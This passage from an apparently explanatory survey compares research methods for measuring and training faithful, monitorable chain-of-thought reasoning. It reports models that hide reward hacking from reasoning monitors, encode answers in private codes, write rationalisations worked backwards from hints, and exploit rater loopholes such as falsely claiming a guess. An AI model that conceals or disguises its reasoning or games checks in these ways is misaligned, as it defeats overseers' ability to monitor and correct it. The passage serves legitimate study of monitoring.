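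Without the penalty for changing what follows a given text, the monitor caught more of the Python cheating (54.5%), but false alarms rose to 20.1% and correct solutions fell from 48.6% to 20.7%. On GPQA, accuracy fell from 46.6% to 27.4%, and the reasoning became almost four times as long. A score that favours unusual answers could contribute to such losses, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

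### Effects on undamaged models

Anwar and colleagues also applied the method to models they had not damaged. They trained a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on three sets of harmful requests, then had a monitor read part of its reasoning and predict whether the response would be safe. The monitor's balanced accuracy, which gives safe and unsafe cases equal weight, rose from 63.8% to 74.6% on HarmBench, from 68.1% to 73.4% on StrongREJECT, and from 64.5% to 69.8% on SORRY-Bench. The reasoning became slightly shorter on all three.

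The monitor's task seems to have become easier because the model less often planned to comply with a harmful request and then gave a safe response. Among partial chains that preceded safe responses on HarmBench, the share containing such a plan fell from 68.8% to 23.6%. The easier task doesn't mean that the responses depended more on the reasoning. CIR did not improve on the safety questions, although it rose sharply for the damaged Python model and the one trained on documents.

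The researchers also looked for passages of reasoning that changed the probability of the model's own final answer by at least ten percentage points. For undamaged GPT-OSS-120B on GPQA, the share of chains with at least one such passage rose from 41.9% to 45.5%, well within the margin of error. The chains also became longer, which gave them more chances to contain such a passage.

Copying again explained little of the improvement. With copied passages deleted, the monitor still caught 35.6% of Python cheating, down from 37.4%. But for GPQA and the maths questions, the researchers counted a copy only if the reasoning contained the complete final response, including labels and formatting. If the response was "Answer: 69", reasoning that said "so it must be 69" would not count. The low copying rates on these questions could therefore leave out many cases where the reasoning plainly stated the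 answer.

One test replaced the reasoning with the answer alone on 50 GPQA questions and recalculated the score, which is measured in thousandths of a nat (the natural-logarithm unit) per token of output.

| Reasoning supplied | Information score |
|---|---|
| Original reasoning | 100.1 |
| Answer alone | 102.7 |
| Original reasoning, then the answer | 105.1 |
| Reasoning from another question, then the answer | −105.9 |

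The answer alone scored as well as the full reasoning, given standard errors of more than 9 on both figures. Anwar and colleagues point out that the answer alone reached only 56% of the theoretical maximum, and argue that real models don't make perfect use of a stated answer. But reaching that maximum requires all 32 attempts at a question to have different outputs, so some of the shortfall may be due to attempts that agreed. In the pen problem, for example, eight attempts stating 69 could score no more than 0.693.

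The best-scoring text kept the reasoning and added the answer, and it also changed the model's outputs least. This reward therefore creates little pressure to delete good reasoning if the model starts with it, or to add reasoning if the model starts with a bare answer.

### Reasoning that other models can finish

*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReMUL, a training method based on the hypothesis that reasoning others can follow is more likely to be faithful. A "speaker" model writes its reasoning and an answer. The researchers cut the reasoning after 25%, 50% and 75% of its lines and give each piece, with the question, to three "listener" models from different developers. Each listener continues the reasoning and gives its own answer. The speaker earns a point for each listener answer that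 matches its own, up to nine, whether or not the answer is correct.

This reward alone made the speaker less accurate. Adding points for correct answers to the same reward didn't solve the problem, because the two signals interfered with each other. ReMUL therefore trains the speaker on correct answers in a separate step after the listener training, adjusting only how it produces the answer and not the reasoning before it.

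The researchers trained Qwen3-14B on 1,250 reasoning problems and tested it on four other benchmarks. These are the averages.

| Training | Accuracy | Hints cited | Early answering | Adding mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 65.9% | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Listener reward only | 48.1% | 69.9% | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Correctness reward only | 54.0% | 63.6% | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| Both in one reward | 49.8% | 63.7% | 0.43 | 0.70 |
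| ReMUL | 53.0% | 68.4% | 0.46 | 0.73 |

ReMUL kept more than half of the listener reward's gain on each faithfulness measure and still improved accuracy. However, its separate correctness step trains the model to give the correct answer even when its reasoning leads to a different one, such as answering 69 when the reasoning leads to 59. This weakens the link between reasoning and answer that the listeners were meant to strengthen, which may be why all three faithfulness scores are slightly lower than under the listener reward alone.

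The hint results are based on few cases. On the hardest benchmark, the rise from 56.7% to 59.3% is a change from 34 acknowledgements of the hint in 60 changed answers to 35 in 59. Only one benchmark had more than 151 changed answers. The model also became slightly more likely to follow hints, and the share of all questions on which it changed its answer without acknowledging the hint fell only from about 13% to 12%.

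Using different listeners seemed to help. When Sivakumaran and colleagues replaced the three listeners with three copies of the speaker, accuracy hardly changed, but most of the gain in hint acknowledgement disappeared. With one randomly chosen listener, accuracy fell below its starting level on both benchmarks they checked.

### What a separate reader can prevent

ReMUL's listeners don't train alongside the speaker, so text that used "blue kettle" to mean 69 would earn few points. The results with copies of the speaker fit this explanation but don't establish it, because the researchers didn't look for codes.

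Every listener can read a plainly stated answer. Cutting the reasoning short removes an answer that appears only at the end, but not one on the first line. If the speaker began with "The answer is 69" and then wrote three lines of working, even the shortest piece would contain the answer, and all nine continuations would probably match. Ordinary working could earn fewer points, since a listener given only the first step might make a mistake later. Sivakumaran and colleagues report no filter for answers stated early.

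The ReMUL models don't seem to have learned the shortcut of stating the answer early. That would have lowered their early-answering score, because they could have answered correctly from a small part of their reasoning, but the score rose on three of the four benchmarks. ReMUL also made the models backtrack less, and they used fewer phrases such as "Wait" and "Hold on" on every benchmark. The researchers see this as clearer reasoning. However, one would also expect less backtracking from a reward for committing to an answer early, because a listener that stops reading before a correction will continue from the mistake.

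Deleting the answer before passing on the text, as SR does, would prevent the most obvious way of gaming the reward, which is to state the answer in the reasoning. RORA rewrites giveaway words for a similar reason. Neither method would show that the speaker had used its reasoning to reach the answer. When Claude worked backwards from a hinted number, a listener could have followed its steps to the same answer without learning that the number came from the hint.

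## Nonsense text and the use of naturalness checks

Replacing a reasoning step with nonsense gives the model an off-distribution input, so the answer's probability may fall only because the text is unusual. Some proposals therefore pair faithfulness scores with a check of naturalness, meaning how closely the text resembles the readable writing the model normally produces. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that AI developers publish indicators of both. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends standard tests of clarity, coherence and faithfulness.

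### Replacing a step with an irrelevant fact

*LIFT* (Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method, first released as FRIT, with several safeguards against nonsense. LIFT replaces one step in a model's chain of thought with an irrelevant fact. The facts come from a collection of about 350,000 simple sums and statements, such as "Tokyo is the capital of Japan", which the team sorted by meaning into 5,000 groups. LIFT finds the group closest to the original step, then picks the fact in that group least like the step. The model rewrites the fact in the style of its own reasoning and continues from there to a new answer.

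The score for the step is the fall in the log-probability of the original answer:

s = ln P(a | q, original reasoning) − ln P(a | q, altered reasoning).

Here q is the question, a is the original answer, and the altered reasoning includes everything the model wrote after the inserted fact. A score of s means the original answer has become e^s times less probable.

In the pen problem, LIFT might replace the opening sentence with "143 pens minus 61 pens leaves 82 pens". The model might continue with "Taking away 15 leaves 67". If the probability of the original answer, 69, falls from 0.98 to 0.05, a factor of about 20, the score is ln(0.98/0.05), or 2.98.

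Swaroop and colleagues then train the model on these altered chains, giving more weight to those with higher scores. They give no weight to the inserted fact or anything before it, so the model learns to write the kind of continuation that followed an irrelevant fact, but not the irrelevant fact itself.

To preserve accuracy, they also add the correct answer to the end of the higher-scoring chains, which works against the main aim. In the pen example, the model would train on reasoning that ends at 67 followed by "Answer: 69", and so learn to get the right answer by ignoring its reasoning.

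### What the safeguards catch and miss

LIFT discards altered chains that score above 8 because its team found that these were typically incoherent. A score of 8 means the original answer has become almost 3,000 times less probable.

Nonsense can easily score less than that. On a true-or-false question, it might lower the probability of the model's answer from 0.98 to 0.5, for a score of 0.67. In the pen problem, nonsense that lowers the probability of 69 to 0.01 scores 4.58. LIFT would keep both pieces of nonsense but discard some sensible text. A model that follows the altered step and gives nearly all its probability to 67 might give 69 a probability of only 0.0001, which scores 9.2. The size of the fall doesn't show whether the text disrupted the model's calculation or led it to a different one.

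The limit also applies only when the team selects training examples. The faithfulness score they report for a finished model is a plain average over all steps.

LIFT also discards scores below 0.5, since in these chains the model usually ignored the inserted fact or corrected itself. But a model *should* ignore "Tokyo is the capital of Japan" when it appears halfway through a sum. Removing these chains leaves no examples of the model noticing an out-of-place sentence and recovering. Similarly, models corrected themselves less often when Yu, Chen and colleagues rewarded sensitivity to planted mistakes.

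The two Qwen models in the study wrote their continuations at a temperature of 1.6, compared with 0.5 for the original chains. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next token. Swaroop and colleagues raised it so that the model would explore other directions instead of returning to its original answer. Some of the fall in the answer's probability may therefore come from the higher temperature rather than the altered step. They could estimate how much by letting the model continue from the unaltered step at the same temperature, but their scoring procedure doesn't include this comparison.

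Rewriting the inserted fact in the model's style removes one source of strangeness. A bare equation in the middle of a paragraph would be off-distribution, and the model might react to the formatting. A well-written irrelevant sentence is still odd in context. But the rewriting instructions also call for content that contradicts the original step rather than being irrelevant to it, and when the model follows them, the test comes closer to adding a plausible mistake.

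The last safeguard penalises drift from the original model. At each token, LIFT compares the trained model's probabilities with those of a frozen copy of the original, and the penalty grows as they diverge. This would discourage strange words, because the frozen copy would give them low probabilities. But the penalty uses the same token weights as the rest of the training, which are zero up to and including the inserted fact. It therefore constrains how the model continues after a disruption but doesn't directly limit how it begins its reasoning. Staying close to the original model also doesn't make reasoning faithful, since the original may already write fluent reasoning that it doesn't use.

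### Higher scores and easier disruption

Swaroop and colleagues trained three models and compared each with a version trained only to give correct final answers. GSM8K and SVAMP are sets of arithmetic word problems.

| Model | Questions | Faithfulness score, comparison | Faithfulness score, LIFT | Accuracy, comparison | Accuracy, LIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 1.16 | 1.71 | 50% | 41% |
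| Mistral-7B | SVAMP | 1.04 | 2.01 | 70% | 69% |
| Mistral-7B | StrategyQA | 0.07 | 0.72 | 77% | 84% |
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 0.58 | 1.33 | 90% | 87% |
| Qwen3-8B | SVAMP | 0.54 | 0.98 | 97% | 95% |
| Qwen3-8B | StrategyQA | 0.09 | 0.45 | 87% | 91% |
| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 0.59 | 1.12 | 90% | 90% |
| Qwen3-4B | SVAMP | 0.47 | 0.91 | 93% | 93% |
| Qwen3-4B | StrategyQA | 0.03 | 0.58 | 87% | 86% |

The faithfulness score rose in all nine comparisons. The largest percentage gain, 1,722%, was for Qwen3-4B on StrategyQA, where the comparison model scored close to zero. On average, replacing a step reduced the probability of the answer by a factor of about 1.03 in the comparison model and about 1.8 after LIFT. Part of each gain may come from the choice of comparison model, because training on final answers alone could weaken a model's dependence on its reasoning.

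The paper reports no significant change in accuracy, but its own table shows Mistral falling from 50% to 41% on GSM8K. With the stated margins of error, five points and two points, the ranges don't overlap. The two-point margin looks too narrow, since 480 questions would normally give about four and a half, but even with the wider margin a nine-point fall is unlikely to be chance. Mistral's rise on StrategyQA is probably real as well, so LIFT seems to have lowered the model's accuracy on one benchmark and raised it on the other.

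A more basic problem is that the score rises when a model becomes easier to disrupt. The comparison version of Qwen3-8B answered 17% of the GSM8K questions correctly without reasoning and 90% with it, so it clearly needed its reasoning. Yet it scored 0.58, half the score of the much weaker Mistral, probably because Qwen more often recovered from an irrelevant fact.

Training without the added correct answers produced the highest faithfulness scores but much lower accuracy. Qwen3-8B reached 3.14 on GSM8K, compared with 1.33 under ordinary LIFT, while its accuracy fell to 39%. Mistral reached 2.29 with an accuracy of 24%. Swaroop and colleagues present this as a trade-off that developers can adjust. Some applications may justify losing accuracy to gain transparency, but a model that is easily misled by irrelevant sentences isn't necessarily more transparent.

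One example asks whether it would be unusual to play happy hardcore, a kind of dance music, at a funeral. The question itself describes the music as energetic and funerals as sombre. Before LIFT, Qwen3-4B wrote four sentences saying that the music is upbeat, funerals are sombre, the two don't go together, and playing it would therefore be unusual. Every sentence scored 0.000. After LIFT, the model wrote three very similar sentences, and each scored about 3.

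A score of 3 means that replacing any one of these sentences cut the probability of the correct answer, "True", to 5% or less, even though the question still contained all the necessary facts. Losing a useful sentence might make a model unsure, but this one moved decisively away from "True", as one would expect if the inserted sentence contradicted the original and the model accepted it. The team describes the sentences written after LIFT as building on one another, and the score shows that they affect the answer more. It doesn't show whether the model is now reasoning from them or has become more likely to accept whatever is inserted.

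Scores on two other tests also improved, although LIFT did not train on them directly. One test replaces a step but keeps the later steps, and the other removes a step and everything after it. Mistral's score on the removal test rose from 3.95 to 5.32 on GSM8K. This is evidence that the gains are not limited to regenerated text. However, a model would also do better on all three tests if it had simply become less sure of its answer whenever its reasoning was unusual. Swaroop and colleagues warn that a model trained with LIFT could appear more faithful than it is, and they recommend independent checks where safety matters.

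### Predictable text

LIFT uses naturalness to limit what goes into a faithfulness score. Evaluators can also measure naturalness separately, and perplexity is the measure that takes the least compute. A reference model assigns a probability to each token in the reasoning. Perplexity is e raised to the average negative log-probability, so random words score high and ordinary prose scores low.

Perplexity is based on an average over all tokens, so a short code is hard to detect in a long chain. Suppose a chain has 40 tokens with an average log-probability of −1, which gives a perplexity of 2.7. If the model replaces two of them with "blue kettle", its private code for 69, and each of those words has a log-probability of −10, perplexity rises to 4.3. In a 400-token chain, the same two words raise it only to 2.8. The paraphrasing test, which rewords the chain, would be more likely to disturb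 the code.

Text with low perplexity can still lack content. Once a model has read a few groups of dots, it can predict the next group with near certainty, so a long row of dots scores as more natural than an explanation. A drift penalty, which compares the text with what the original model would have written in its place, should catch the dots, but not "The answer is 69", which almost any model might write.

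### Legibility and coverage

Judges can catch bare answers by checking for missing steps. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) proposes having a language model rate each chain from 0 to 4 on two scales, legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether the person who asked the question could follow the text, and the text has to be in the language of the question. Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning that person would need to reach the same answer.

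By these definitions, the two sentences of working for the pen problem should score 4 on both scales. "The answer is 69" is perfectly legible but should score 0 for coverage. A row of dots should also score 0 for coverage, as should filler that withholds the answer until the last line. Coverage therefore penalises much of the degenerate text that rewarding dependence or predictability can encourage.

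The Google DeepMind team tested their rater, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on good chains they deliberately damaged. Encoding the text or rewriting it in a fictional language lowered the legibility score from nearly 100% of the maximum to between 0% and 50%. Removing paragraphs or an important step lowered the coverage score and often left legibility high. The two scales therefore respond to different faults, at least when the faults are this obvious.

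They then rated five models on difficult questions, using only the questions each model had answered correctly. They chose hard questions because a model is more likely to need its written reasoning to answer them, and correct answers because a confused model may write confused text. Legibility ranged from 97.3% to 99.9% and coverage from 95.3% to 99.4%. Emmons and colleagues consider most differences between the models negligible. Scores this close to the maximum could help detect a later decline, but they do little to distinguish the models.

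The scales have loopholes, some of them deliberate. On multiple-choice questions, a chain gets full marks for coverage if the model states in it that it guessed at random, because admitting to a guess is transparent. The team points out that a model could exploit this rule by reasoning badly and then claiming to have guessed, and suggests checking that such claims are rare. If a chain contains a derivation of the correct answer, passages that contradict it don't lower the coverage score.

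Emmons and colleagues say that their scales do not measure faithfulness or test models that are trying to evade a monitor. Their coverage scale measures something like sufficiency for a human reader, so it can't show how the model reached the answer.

### Why fluent reasoning can pass every check

The funeral example shows that these checks can reveal little about whether an answer depends on the written reasoning. Both versions of Qwen3-4B wrote clear, ordinary sentences that justified the answer. A reader would find both convincing, and a rater should score both highly for legibility and coverage. Yet replacing a step changed the answer in only one of them.

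Steps that a model works out backwards from a hinted number, as Claude did, can also score well on perplexity, legibility and coverage. These checks don't alter the prompt or the reasoning, so they can't detect where the steps came from.

Jacovi and Goldberg argued that human plausibility ratings have the same limitation. These ratings may also favour the wrong text. If a model writes "A Stanford professor guessed 72, so I will answer 72", its argument is poor but possibly honest. Invented working that arrives at 72 would look more professional, so people rating how convincing the reasoning is would prefer it, whereas people rating coverage could give the admission full marks.

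Naturalness checks are most useful for rejecting text that clearly doesn't work as an explanation. A row of dots, or a chain that only the model that wrote it can read, should not count as a success even if its faithfulness score is high. Among chains that all read well, a slightly higher readability score is almost no evidence of which one the model used.

### Rewarding the appearance of reasoning

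Adding a naturalness check to the training reward is meant to stop a model from raising its faithfulness score by writing nonsense, but it also trains the model on how its reasoning looks. The easiest way to make the reasoning look better may be to leave things out.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage about this effect from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analysed an existing small training run, not part of any production model, to estimate what happens when training acts on a model's written reasoning. The analysis looked at shortcuts (often called reward hacking), which are ways of getting a high reward without doing the task as intended.

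During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone monitoring only the reasoning might have concluded that the model was behaving better.

If those features track the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The number taken silently rose from about 11 to 46, while the number mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. Open discussion became much sparser, but at the end of the run a monitor could still have found some mention of almost two-thirds of the shortcuts.

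In a comparable Google run, the process scoring the model no longer had access to its reasoning, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. Training pressure on the reasoning therefore probably caused the model to stop mentioning shortcuts in the other run, although the evidence comes from one pair of runs.

OpenAI researchers had earlier deliberately included a chain-of-thought monitor in the training reward. According to *CoT Monitoring* (2025), this produced more capable and better-aligned coding agents as long as the optimisation was light. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, thezvi recounts that models learned to hide their intentions under enough optimisation pressure, and argues that developers should never train on the signal they use to detect misbehaviour, because doing so teaches the model to evade detection.

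Light or accidental grading of a model's reasoning may do little damage. OpenAI later discovered that it had accidentally graded some models' reasoning, and concluded that substantial effects were unlikely. An outside assessment, Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, found OpenAI's evidence largely reassuring. Its author wrote that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

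A perplexity penalty could discourage a model from admitting in its reasoning that it is cheating. A well-behaved reference model would seldom write "The tests check only two cases, so I will store their outputs", so a penalty for unusual text would discourage that sentence along with the gibberish. This prediction is based on how the penalty works, not on an experiment. The danger may be smaller than when the reward includes a monitor for misbehaviour, because the penalty does not specifically target admissions. A plausibility reward seems riskier, since a judge scoring how convincing the reasoning is has a direct reason to mark the admission down.

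Developers can avoid the problem by using the checks only to evaluate a model, not to reward it during training. Emmons and colleagues recommend using their ratings this way, to test a model before release. Filtering training examples, as LIFT does, falls between evaluation and reward. The model gets no reward for each natural-looking sentence, but it still learns from text chosen partly for how natural it looks.

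### How far models can control their reasoning

Training could reinforce reasoning that reveals less, so Google's model need not have planned to leave anything out. A model might also hide things deliberately if it could control its chain of thought. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026) measures this ability, which the company calls controllability.

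The test, CoT-Control, pairs more than 13,000 benchmark problems with instructions about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters, avoid certain words, or add a given word to every sentence. The score is the share of chains of thought that comply. In one example from the paper, *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, a model has to reason about a genetics problem without writing "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with instructions of this kind only 5% of the time.

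The frontier models in OpenAI's study scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction but kept doing so, so they had not simply misunderstood it. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised scores only slightly. Larger models had somewhat more control, but longer reasoning reduced it. Further reinforcement learning cut one small model's score more than tenfold.

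OpenAI considered this good news for monitoring, but cautioned that nobody knew why control was so low or whether it would stay low. Forkast, a news site, reports that the score rose from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI confirms that the newer model controls its reasoning better, and adds that it is less likely to include incriminating information in that reasoning and is harder to monitor. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out before the test existed, scores higher than any current model.

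In November, Wang and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability, but the March result was that more reinforcement learning reduced it. The March result came from training a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, so the effect may depend on the model or on what the training rewards.

OpenAI describes its CoT-Control test as a proxy because a model can follow an instruction to avoid a word without deciding to conceal anything. A low score doesn't guarantee honest reasoning, since direct training pressure can remove information without any deliberate control. But the test's instructions mostly concern wording and style, which are also much of what a naturalness check examines. If a model can hardly keep one word out of its reasoning, ordinary-looking text is unlikely to be a deliberate disguise. The same text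 is weaker evidence against disguise if the model follows such instructions 60.9% of the time.

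## Combining several tests to tell failures apart

A necessity score can show that deleting the reasoning makes an answer less probable, but not why. The model may have been following the steps, reading a private code in them, or using the extra forward passes that any text provides. Rewording the text or replacing it with something irrelevant affects the answer differently in each case, so several tests together can separate cases that look the same on one test.

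In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Manqing Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) built a set of three metrics intended to distinguish post-hoc rationalisation from two other failures. In encoded reasoning, the text carries useful information through a scheme that an ordinary reader can't follow. In filler reasoning, which they call internalised, the model works out the answer internally while writing text unrelated to the problem.

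### One formula, three changes

All three metrics start from the answer probability p after the model's own reasoning. The experimenters then make one change and record the probability p′ of the same answer. For necessity and substantivity, the score is

score = (ln p − ln p′) / −(ln p + ln p′).

The Necessity metric removes the reasoning and tells the model not to write any. Substantivity replaces it with reasoning about an unrelated problem. Paraphrasability has another model reword the reasoning while keeping its meaning and length. Its formula has the opposite sign, so higher scores are healthier on every metric. A rewording that barely changes the answer's probability scores about 0, and one that reduces it to nearly zero scores close to −1.

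In the pen problem, removing the reasoning lowered the probability of 69 from 0.98 to 0.20, which gives a necessity score of 1.59/1.63, or 0.98.

Liu and colleagues expected each kind of reasoning to leave its own pattern.

| Reasoning | Necessity | Paraphrasability | Substantivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | positive | about 0 | positive |
| Encoded | positive | negative | positive |
| Filler | positive | about 0 | about 0 |
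| Post-hoc | about 0 | no clear prediction | no clear prediction |

A necessity test alone can't tell encoded text from filler, because both pass. A model that reads a code needs the code to be there, and a model that calculates while writing filler needs the forward passes. Rewording the text, or replacing it with an irrelevant passage, should make the code unreadable but leave the filler model unaffected, since it still gets its forward passes whatever the words are.

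### Confidence and the necessity score

The denominator keeps the score between −1 and 1, whereas a model can raise a plain difference in log-probability without limit. But the denominator also makes the score very sensitive to the model's initial certainty.

| Probability with reasoning | Probability without it | Fall in log-probability | Necessity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 2.30 | 0.62 |
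| 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.20 | 0.91 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

A fall from 0.90 to 0.10, which would usually change the answer, scores 0.91, but a fall from 0.99 to 0.90 still scores 0.83 even though it would seldom change the answer. The model with the highest score in the table is 99% sure of its answer without any reasoning.

This happens because the score depends only on the ratio of ln p′ to ln p. As p approaches 1, ln p approaches zero and the ratio grows without limit, even if the change in probability is small. The stronger model in the pen problem gives 69 a probability of 0.99 with its reasoning and 0.97 without, so it scores 0.50. If further training raised the 0.99 to 0.999 and left the 0.97 unchanged, the score would rise to 0.94.

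Confidence alone can therefore inflate the score, and training often makes models more confident. Liu and colleagues recommend tracking their metrics during training to catch problems early. A developer who did so might see necessity rise even though the model depended on its reasoning just as much as before. Reporting p and p′ next to the score would show whether higher confidence caused the rise.

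### Models trained to fail

To check the metrics, the team needed models with known failures. They chose three kinds of puzzle that a small model, Qwen3-4B, solved less than 20% of the time without reasoning and more than 90% with it. The puzzles involved making a string of 0s and 1s alternate, counting business days, and finding the largest connected area in a grid. The team trained versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, on 5,000 examples of each kind.

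The healthy version learned from correct worked solutions. The encoded version learned from the same solutions with numbers and key terms swapped for unrelated words, and its prompt included the full list of substitutions. The filler version learned to write reasoning about a different puzzle and then give the correct answer to the puzzle in its prompt. The post-hoc version had the correct answer in its prompt and learned to write the ordinary solution.

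As training went on, each metric separated the model it was meant to detect from the healthy version. Necessity did this for the post-hoc model, paraphrasability for the encoded one, and substantivity for the filler one. On the grid puzzle, the paraphrasability signal was clearest early in training and then faded. The encoded model was supposed to pass the substantivity test, but its results were mixed.

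These results are encouraging, but the experiment made detection easy. When the team removed the post-hoc model's reasoning, the new prompt still contained the correct answer, so any model that could copy a number from its prompt would score close to zero on necessity. Post-hoc rationalisation is harder to detect in ordinary use, because the model has reached an answer it wasn't given.

The filler model's low substantivity score is also close to guaranteed. The test replaced its reasoning, which was already about an unrelated puzzle, with reasoning of the same kind and kept the same prompt, so the probability was unlikely to change much. For the healthy, encoded and post-hoc models, the test changed the prompt as well as the reasoning, so some of the effect may have come from the new instructions.

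The filler model didn't always do hidden calculation, either. By the end of training it solved 98% of the binary-string puzzles, but only 48% of the grid puzzles and 11% of the calendar puzzles, so it had mostly stopped solving the calendar puzzles. The metric uses the probability of whatever answer the model gave, right or wrong, so it can't distinguish a silent calculation from a guess and has to be read alongside accuracy.

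The paraphrasability effect was very small. The encoded model's average scores were −0.037, −0.048 and −0.020 across three combinations of rewording model and settings. A score of −0.037 corresponds to a fall in answer probability from 0.90 to about 0.893. The standard deviations were larger than the averages, ranging from 0.043 to 0.059. The metric might detect encoding across hundreds of chains, but it would be of little use for judging one. At least for this metric, that weakens the team's suggestion that the metrics are light enough to run on a model in production. The effect may be small because a rewording model that doesn't know the code leaves many of the code words in place.

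Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that they assume the model was healthy before its damaging training, which may be false. They add that removing or replacing the reasoning may inflate the scores of some model families, particularly those trained heavily on one format, by pushing them further off-distribution than others.

### What models can do with filler

The filler failure was once mostly theoretical. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a tiny model, with 34 million parameters, to decide whether any three items in a list cancelled out. It reached 100% accuracy with rows of dots before the answer but failed the task without them. On a related task with pairs, it reached 94% with the dots. The model learned to use the dots only when its training also included worked solutions whose steps could be done independently, rather than just ordinary solutions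 where each step builds on the last.

That fits the paper's theory that extra dots let a model do more calculations in parallel but, unlike written reasoning, don't let it carry out a longer sequence of dependent steps. Filler didn't help Claude 2 or GPT-3.5, which were commercial models of the time.

Newer models do gain from filler tokens without special training. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, 2025), Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer fairly easy competition maths questions immediately. Its accuracy rose from 45% to 51% when a string of counting numbers came before the answer. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models with the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. Nine scored higher on nested arithmetic and nine on four-digit multiplication, though some gains were too small to rule out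 chance. Opus 4.5 rose from 45.8% to 57.0% on the arithmetic and from 71.8% to 81.8% on the multiplication.

The same team told Opus 4.5 to multiply two numbers but to withhold the result if it was odd. The model withheld 33.5% of the odd results without filler and 44.5% with filler, and its multiplication was equally accurate in both cases. The filler was the same for every question, so nobody could tell from it whether the model had checked if the result was odd.

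These gains are small compared with those from written reasoning, and the substantivity score would probably miss them. Suppose filler raises the probability of 69 in the pen problem from 0.20 to 0.30. Substantivity compares the 0.30 with the 0.98 that the full reasoning gives, so the score is 0.97. The necessity score is 0.98, so the model does well on both. Comparing filler with no reasoning at all, as the original filler-token test did, would detect the hidden computation directly. Substantivity is suited to more extreme cases, in which filler helps nearly as much as the real reasoning.

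The choice of filler also affects accuracy. On multiplication, Qwen3.5-397B got 90.6% right without filler. A list of Fibonacci numbers raised this slightly, but lists of animals, fruits or colours cut it to almost zero because the model abandoned the short answer format and wrote long outputs. A substantivity test using such lists would show a large effect unrelated to the content of the original reasoning.

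Gains from filler don't always mean the model is calculating in it. In one setting, Baherwani and colleagues stopped the filler from drawing on anything before it, including the question, and the benefit remained. They suggest the filler may have changed how the model spread its attention. But in *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), filler helped DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 only when it came between the question and the answer. On questions that required adding two recalled facts, Kimi K2's score rose from 27.3% to 35.6%. When the researchers copied the model's stored internal states for the filler from one question to another, the outputs swapped too, so the filler in those models was carrying information about the question.

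### Outside readers, blocked attention and gradients

Jia and colleagues designed their metrics to measure sufficiency, completeness and necessity without planting a hint or writing a new test for each task. With P, C and A again standing for the prompt, the chain of thought and the answer, their sufficiency score is

H_q(A | C),

the uncertainty about the answer that remains for a separate reference model, q, after it reads the reasoning. Lower is better. Using a separate model means that a private code earns no credit, and neither does a row of dots.

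For completeness and necessity, they go back to the original model and block parts of its attention, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier text. Blocking the answer's access to the prompt gives one set of answer probabilities, written p(A | C). Blocking its access to the reasoning gives another, p(A | P). They compare each with the normal probabilities, p(A | P, C):

completeness (KL-DE) = D_KL( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | C) ), lower is better;

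necessity (KL-Nec) = D_KL( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P) ), higher is better.

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each possible answer, it takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, then averages these logarithms using the normal probabilities as weights. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. With the earlier probabilities for the pen problem, and assuming 59 is the only other answer the model considers, KL-Nec is 0.98 ln(0.98/0.20) + 0.02 ln(0.02/0.80), or 1.48, which means the model needs its reasoning. KL-DE is only 0.01, so the question adds almost nothing once the reasoning is there.

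As *CASE* pointed out, blocking access to the prompt leaves intact the internal states that the model formed while it could still see the question. *Reading Between the Dots* shows how much this can matter. If the filler's internal states carry information from the question to the answer, a row of dots should pass both this completeness test and the necessity test. Of these three measures, only the outside reader could still reject it.

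The other pair of metrics uses gradients. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, and the gradient measures how fast the answer's log-probability would change if someone nudged those numbers slightly. If g is the size of this gradient for a token,

Grad-DE = (sum of g over the prompt) / (sum of g over all tokens);

Grad-Nec = (sum of g over the reasoning) / (sum of g over all tokens).

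A low Grad-DE and a high Grad-Nec suggest that the answer is more sensitive to the reasoning than to the prompt. Computing these scores doesn't require deleting anything, so the model runs on intact input. But gradients describe only the effects of tiny changes, so they don't show what the model would do if a whole step were missing. Computing them also requires access to the model's weights.

### Longer reasoning and stated answers

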